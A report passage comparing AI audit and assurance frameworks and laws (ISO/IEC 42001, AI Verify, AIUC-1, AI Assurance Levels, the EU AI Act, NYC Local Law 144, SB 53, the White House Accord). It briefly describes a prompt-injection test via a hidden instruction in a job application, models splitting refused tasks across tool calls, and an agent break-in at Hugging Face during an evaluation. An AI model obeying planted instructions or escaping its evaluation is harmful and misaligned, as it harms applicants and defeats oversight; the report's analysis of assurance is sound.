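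Outside bodies, many of them accredited, certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* understates this role by grouping the standard with NIST's framework as a tool mainly for internal use. The certifier first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Customers usually see the certificate and its scope but not the auditor's detailed findings.

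Certifying a company's management system under ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify its models. Suppose the hiring company's procedure requires a fairness test before each release and a manager's decision on the result. The certifier picks three releases and finds a test report and a signed decision for each, but does not have to run any job applications through the model. In the latest release, the impact ratio was 0.72, and the manager accepted the risk and scheduled retraining for the spring. The company could still be certified while selling that model, because it followed its procedure and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio.

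The certificate still has some value, because a company with working procedures should have the test reports, change logs and approvals that a later audit of the model would need. But a buyer should read the certificate's scope first, since a company can certify one department or product line and leave out another.

### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify tests individual systems. The country's media and technology regulator launched it in 2022 and made the software public in 2023. It covers 11 principles. For some, the company answers questions about its process and points to documents, for example on who can overrule the system. For fairness, robustness and explainability, the software also runs technical tests on the model. The original toolkit handles conventional models that classify cases or predict numbers, and a separate one, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

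The company can run AI Verify on its own computers, so nobody outside has to see its model or data. The software produces a report with the company's answers and the measurements. There is no pass or fail result, because the company and the report's readers decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

For the hiring model, the company would choose the groups, the fairness measure and the test applications. It would get figures on how the model treats each group, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a certifier to measure. However, a company that runs the software itself can change the test data until it likes the figures, then show employers only the last report. The figures would be much better evidence if an independent tester chose the applications.

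### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, partnered with a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They combine an established examination of a company's controls with a test of its AI agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

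SOC 2 is an established framework in which a licensed accountant examines an organisation's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For example, a control might allow only two named engineers to change a hiring model's prompt. The accountant would check who made each change in a sample from the past six months. The customer receives a detailed report with the accountant's opinion. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* stresses that the opinion covers only the controls and period in scope and does not guarantee against security problems. The opinion is also not a certificate like those accredited bodies issue for ISO standards, as Control Institute's *Assurance Engagement* explains.

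SOC 2 predates AI agents, and the AICPA is only now adapting it. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft that adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants may use them earlier. Under the current criteria, accountants use points of focus as guidance and don't have to assess each one, so a report under the new criteria may not cover all the additions.

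AIUC-1 is meant to fill this gap for agents. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to the audit firm Sensiba, certification combines a review of governance with technical evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. For an agent that arranges job interviews, a tester might submit an application containing a hidden instruction to email out the other candidates' details. A SOC 2 examination would check who can change that agent's permissions, but might not reveal that the agent follows instructions hidden in applications.

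The pairing also includes new tests every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Quarterly testing suits products whose models and prompts change often. Desai has a commercial interest in the scheme, since her firm became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, as Schellman (2026) announced in February. She nevertheless warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

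This is a risk with AIUC-1 because the seller decides which agent to submit and the standard does not define what counts as an agent. The hiring company could certify its interview scheduler and leave out the model that ranks applicants. AIUC-1 also has less institutional backing than the other half of the pairing. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, calls it a commercial initiative of a single small company.

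### Carnegie Mellon's assurance framework

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that most existing tools cover either a company's process or its product. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they propose a framework for outside assessors that examines both, from the first idea for a system to its monitoring in use. It works as follows:

1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. For the hiring model, recruiters are the end-users and applicants are the affected community.
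2. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each role was at each stage, which tells the assessor whom to ask about what.
3. The assessor interviews these people with a prepared list of questions and collects the data, code, models and documents.
4. A maturity matrix covers 41 topics. For each, the assessor scores the team's process and the resulting outcome from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading").
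5. The assessor turns the scores into a rating for each stage and for the whole system, and writes a report. Its recommendations say what the team must do to reach the next score.

The matrix describes each score in words. For example, a team scores 1 for its monitoring process if it has not thought about how to monitor the system, and 4 if it has a plan for tracking data, outputs and wider effects and intends to interview users and affected people regularly. The researchers based the criteria on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems, because no accepted standard was detailed enough.

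The weakest score decides the overall rating:

| Lowest of the 82 scores | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Could not be scored for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| 1 | 2: below baseline industry expectations |
| 2 | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| 3 or 4 | 4: follows best practice |

A company gains nothing by hiding a damaging record, since missing evidence produces the lowest rating. But a system with 81 top scores and a single 1 gets the same rating as a system with 82 scores of 1. Readers therefore need the chart of individual scores, which the report template includes.

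The researchers tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, revised the questions, and then interviewed seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. The firm had already abandoned its tool, and the agency was still testing its system.

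The interviews exposed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use the system wanted to know its effect on people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system and had taken some of the knowledge with them when they left. The researchers concluded that an assessment is most valuable early, when problems are easier to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

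They also presented the framework to six specialists, mostly from finance and the car industry, for about ten minutes each. Most found it complete and easy to learn. Some expected assessors to reach inconsistent scores, and one thought it suited general-purpose models less well. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for a third-party assessment.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the scoring of outcomes. They interviewed nobody from an affected community, and they found the specialists through their own contacts. They also did not follow any organisation to see whether its AI improved after it received the recommendations. The funders included NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells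 assurance services.

### AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues applies to companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available. Auditors would check these companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with regulations, good industry practice and the companies' own policies. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

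Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable version without the same safeguards. The company may change a filter after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out in pieces when a program gives it tools and a long task. Strong protections on the public product matter little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded training cluster.

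An audit that could rule out all of these would be slow and expensive, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence readers should place in the auditor's conclusion. A company can do badly at any level, and a finding of poor safeguards would be stronger evidence of danger in a level 3 audit than in a level 1 audit.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still go undetected |
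|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Tests and documents revealed no glaring problems in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data, logs and computing records; interviews across the company | The company ran its safety tests and followed its release rules in the cases sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
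| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company's main claims are true, and it has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complies, even if it is assumed to be trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

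The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself, such as how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of its release decisions, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use.

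They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it. The first pilots had taken place by January, and even a limited outside check is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where a mistaken conclusion could do more harm. Their example of this group is companies that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

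The two highest levels are research goals because they depend on tools that do not yet work at the necessary scale, such as proofs of training and reliable accounts of all the computing a company uses. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its methods include destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think a US–China agreement on AI safety might need this much certainty.

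Cost also limits the choice of audit level. An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain.

Real audits don't always fit one level. METR's assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026 came close to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and access to confidential records. But METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and even AAL-1 includes direct access to the system under audit. A single number would hide either the assessment's depth or its largest gap, so auditors who adopt the scale should also state the duration, access and methods.

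### Two verdicts on one hiring model

The hiring company could pass ISO/IEC 42001 certification and fail under the Carnegie Mellon framework in the same month. Suppose it has clear policies, complete records and a manager who reviews every fairness test. A certifier samples the records, finds that staff follow the procedures, and issues the certificate.

An outside assessor then applies the maturity matrix to the ranking model and learns in interviews that nobody on the team asked how recruiters drew up shortlists before the model existed. Under "organisational feasibility", a team that has not considered how people do the task today scores 1. Even if every other score is 3 or 4, the model is rated 2 overall, which is below baseline industry expectations.

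Both verdicts are right by their own criteria. The certifier checked whether the company controls its AI work through a functioning system, and the assessor checked whether the team met a minimum standard on each of 41 topics. A careful five-person startup might get the opposite results, scoring well on every topic but failing to get the certificate because it has never audited its own management system.

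Neither verdict would tell an employer the model's impact ratio, which someone would have to measure separately.

### Coverage across the lifecycle

The frameworks also differ in where they look. This table shows the evidence that each one calls for at each stage:

| Framework | Data collection | Training | Testing | Deployment | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Datasheet | Model card and design records | Auditors' own tests | Risk review before launch | Optional new tests |
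| NIST framework | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures and sampled records | Procedures and sampled records | Procedures and sampled records | Procedures and sampled records | Yearly audit of procedures |
| AI Verify | Company's answers and documents | Company's answers and documents | Technical tests, often by the company | Company's answers and documents | Only if someone repeats the tests |
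| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Controls over data | Little | Tests of the chosen agent | Controls in use | Quarterly tests |
| Carnegie Mellon | Interviews and records | Interviews, code and records | Review of the team's tests | Interviews and records | Review of monitoring; repeat assessments |
| AAL-1 | Little | Company's statements | Auditors' own tests | Overview of safeguards | None |
| AAL-2 | Samples | Samples of logs and computing records | Auditors' own tests, and repeats of the company's | Check that the tested model is in use | Some monitoring |
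| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Full access | Logs with cryptographic evidence | Tests with white-box access | Continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring |

The largest gap in these frameworks is in checking how a developer trained its model. Below AAL-3, they all rely on documents, interviews or samples, which could not confirm the hiring company's claim that it never used a client's past decisions. An auditor would have to add the checks of training segments and data described earlier, whichever framework the contract specifies.

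The retirement of AI systems also gets little attention. NIST's framework includes procedures for phasing a system out safely, but the Carnegie Mellon lifecycle ends with monitoring, and Raji and colleagues' process mostly ends before launch. If a company deletes a model's weights and logs at retirement, nobody can re-examine the model's past decisions.

A certificate or SOC 2 report for the company that supplies the hiring scores also doesn't cover what employers do with them. ISO/IEC 42001 applies even to organisations that only use AI, so an employer could seek its own certificate.

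## What laws and voluntary agreements require

The frameworks in the previous section bind a company only if it adopts them or a customer insists. A law can also bind companies that don't want to keep records or let auditors in, but few laws require an outside audit. New York City requires one every year for hiring tools, while the EU will let the hiring company assess its own model. None of the laws below requires a yearly independent audit of the most advanced general models.

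| Instrument | Outside check | What the checker can see | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required for some biometric systems and some regulated products | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office may evaluate a model | The model and its source code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
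| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly independent audit | All relevant data and premises | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit | Not specified | $1,500 per violation per day |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None required | Not specified | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| White House Accord | External auditor | Not specified | None |

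### The EU AI Act's new dates

The AI Act sets the most detailed of these requirements. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm note Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendment took effect three days after its publication on 24 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives these dates:

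| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a system meets a harmonised standard (one the EU has requested and officially listed), the law presumes that it meets the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

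Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus mostly delayed them without fixing the problem. The delay matters to auditors because the company that sells the hiring model has no duty under the Act to keep logs or technical documentation until December 2027.

The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. The hiring company could therefore start selling its model in November 2027 and keep the same design for years without assessing it under the Act. If it built the model for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changed.

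### Records for a high-risk system

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk system. The Act lets providers (the companies that supply AI systems) declare that a system on the high-risk list poses little risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as a model that ranks job applicants. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can face a fine.

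The provider of a high-risk system has to keep three main kinds of record:

- **Technical documentation**, which it must write before selling the system and then keep up to date. It covers the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and trade-offs, the computing resources, and the origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data.
- **Quality management documents**, which describe its procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents.
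- **Logs**, which the system must generate automatically throughout its life.

The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on sale. The minimum for logs is six months, although the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. If an applicant rejected in June complains in September, the log should therefore still exist, but it may be gone if the applicant waits a year.

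The Act is also vague about what a hiring system's log must contain. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, it specifies only what the logs must help to detect or monitor. A provider might therefore argue that its log complies without a hash of the weights or the employer's cut-off score. The logging article doesn't require a hash chain or an outside deposit either, so an auditor may receive a log that the company could have altered.

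The testing rules leave similar choices to the provider. The provider must examine its data for bias and test the system against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. The provider must define the threshold before the test, so if the hiring company recorded a minimum ratio of 0.8 in March, it could not quietly accept 0.72 in May. An auditor would want a dated commitment to that record.

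Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hiring company discovered that an update had led to illegal discrimination, it would probably have to report this.

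### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry them out.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
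| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The provider or a notified body, depending on the law for that product |

The hiring company belongs in the second row. It checks its own quality management system and documentation, and confirms that it developed the model as described. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. This assessment is a first-party audit, so nobody outside the company needs to have seen the model, though an employer could easily mistake the marking for outside approval.

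If the standards and substitute specifications are still missing in December 2027, a provider of face identification will have to use a notified body. The hiring company can assess itself with or without them. The Commission can require notified bodies for the second row too, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the extra work.

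A notified body can read the documentation and the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model and its weights only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This order works for checking records but is poorly suited to finding backdoors or manipulated answers, which may require inspecting the model.

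A certificate from a notified body lasts up to four years for systems on the list of high-risk uses and up to five for regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever did the first one. However, if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the Act does not count a change as substantial if the provider described it in the original documentation. A company could describe monthly updates in advance and then sell new weights every month under the original assessment, so an employer still needs to ask when somebody last tested the version it uses.

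### Checks after a system goes on sale

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, can obtain full access to a high-risk system's documentation and datasets and can request logs that the provider controls. To see the source code, they must show that they need it to assess the system and that checks based on the data and documents were insufficient or have been exhausted.

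Authorities that enforce discrimination law can ask for documents too. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the hiring model discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of it. This is the Act's best route to an outside test of the model, but someone must first have a reason to suspect a problem. The rejected applicant can help by submitting a complaint or asking the employer to explain the model's role in the decision.

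If an authority finds that the system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. It can also impose a fine. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in the table for large companies and the lower for small ones. A start-up that provides hiring software and has €2 million in yearly turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000 for breaking its obligations as a provider, which may be less than the cost of complying.

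The Omnibus moved some of this work to the AI Office, which now supervises most systems built on a general model from the same provider, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and appoint independent auditors to help. If the hiring company builds on another developer's model, the national authority remains in charge. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model if the developer won't provide it.

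### General-purpose models in the EU

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model was trained and tested, along with the test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish the training-content summary described earlier. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

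Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk is roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation.

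The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further. Companies may sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and most of the leading Western developers did, although Meta refused. Signatories with a systemic-risk model agree to have independent outside evaluators test it, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while few organisations can do this work.

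European Parliament Research notes that the Code doesn't give signatories the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, and the Commission had not requested standards for general models by October 2026. A company that follows the Code may therefore still have to answer the AI Office's questions. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

The AI Office can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, as it first did in August 2026. If that information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access to the model, explicitly including source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict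 or withdraw the model. Refusing access can lead to a fine.

The European Commission has adopted a separate regulation on how it conducts these evaluations, selects experts and runs proceedings that can lead to a fine. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft would let the Commission request a model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, supported these powers as a useful clarification of the Act's shorter wording.

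METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic invited it, whereas the AI Office needs no invitation. But the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. Parts of an AI Office evaluation could therefore be withheld from the public, as parts of METR's report were.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the law, such as the duty to assess how its recommendation system might spread illegal content or harm children.

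The company has to answer the auditor's questions and provide access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then issues a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

Companies must publish these audit reports. They can remove confidential information, but they must then send regulators the complete version and explain the removals. A rule like this would have helped with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where no authority automatically received the unredacted report. The AI Act could have copied this system for general-purpose models, but it relies on evaluations that the AI Office chooses to carry out.

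### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to tools that "substantially assist" hiring or promotion decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

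The audit consists mostly of calculations. *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, comparing each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

An auditor can do all this with a table of applicants and results, without seeing the model, its training data or its code. The law therefore gives little protection against a company that supplies selective or altered data. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

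The city could also issue fines for failing to audit or publish. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the penalties at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe $50,000 to $150,000.

#### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined whether employers were following the law several months after enforcement began. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded what the search was like for a job applicant. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

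The investigators could not tell how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers, so these figures are not compliance rates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition and don't have to disclose their decision. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may not use a scoring tool, or may have decided that its recruiters' judgement matters more than the score.

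The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If only 40 did, 18 audit reports would mean that 45% complied. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%. Neither the researchers nor job applicants can tell how many employers used one. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

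#### How well the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. According to *Local Law 144 statistics*, the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the auditors called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department has since promised to look for violations more actively.

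The 17 cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies may not represent the city's employers. But the department and the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found very different results, so the low number of violations the city has recorded is weak evidence of how many there are. The Comptroller's numbers also support the more pessimistic reading of *Null Compliance*, though they don't establish what share of the missing reports was illegal.

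The city could make the law much easier to enforce by requiring every employer that uses software to score applicants to file a statement saying whether the law covers it and why. An auditor could then compare that statement with the decision logs. If a recruiter rejected everyone who scored below 70 without opening their applications, the employer could hardly claim that the score was a minor factor.

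### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and, with each new model, publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

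The law doesn't require outside review. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and each model report must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years so that an investigator could examine it later. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

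Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term is narrow. According to Goyal and colleagues, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger the duty to report, because the definition centres on death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and their attack caused no known injuries.

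A lawyer might dispute part of this. The clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls exempts only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, and did not intend them to break out. But the clause also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, which the state would have trouble proving. A simpler rule would require developers to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whatever the developer was testing.

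New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law on safety frameworks and disclosure, and likewise does not require outside audits. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, but this covers only incidents that meet the law's definition. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A regulator with its own specialist staff may ask better questions about a framework than an emergency agency would.

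### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

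1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They should also prevent it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives the auditors' reports.

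The structure resembles that of financial audits at large companies. Sending the auditor's findings to the board prevents the managers who run the controls from keeping a bad report to themselves. But the Accord does not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed to the following dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

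| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 30 December, then receive its first report years later. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the minimum standards are due. Until those standards exist, auditors will have no agreed criterion to apply, and the companies being audited will have helped write the standards.

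The Accord and the White House statement also describe the auditor's job differently. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls mainly by sampling records, as in a SOC 2 examination, but monitoring a model's safety would require repeated tests and continuing access. The Accord doesn't settle what the auditor may see, so each company will have to negotiate that with its auditor.

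The Accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the text says that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers.

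## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

Six AI companies have agreed under the White House Accord to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. But as Desai points out, the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet this commitment with audits of very different quality. Employers have nearly as much freedom when they choose someone to check their hiring models.

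### The candidates

| Auditor | Expertise | Access | Source of money | Power to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the system and its history | Usually the deepest | The company | Only if management agrees | Over colleagues, if management backs it |
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | Testing advanced models | Whatever the company grants | Donors, often with free use of companies' models | Depends on the contract | None |
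| Accounting or consulting firm | Controls and records; some also test models | Set by contract | Usually the audited company | Report often goes only to the client and its customers | None |
| Accredited certifier | Management systems | Documents, staff and sampled records | The audited company | Certificate is public, findings usually are not | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Government body | Varies; some have strong technical teams | By agreement or by law | Taxpayers | Limited by secrecy rules | Strong for the EU's AI Office; the UK's AI Security Institute relies on cooperation |
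| Academics or journalists without consent | Varies | The public product, and whatever sources leak | Universities, grants or readers | Free, but with a risk of lawsuits | None |

No type of auditor combines deep access, funding from outside the audited company and freedom to publish. ProPublica was free to publish its findings about COMPAS but had no access to the internal records of the company that made it. An internal team at that company could have read everything but kept its findings private.

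Expertise is also divided. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, since even a million documents would get them no further than none.

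Commercial evaluators' tests also have gaps. The contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary between prompts.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

Auditors who depend on a client for their next contract have a reason to avoid upsetting it. In the best-known example, from finance, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the US energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. The fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who looked after Enron had far more to lose than the firm did, so being large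 relative to a contract doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence.

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The conflict may not fully explain this, since the agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country.

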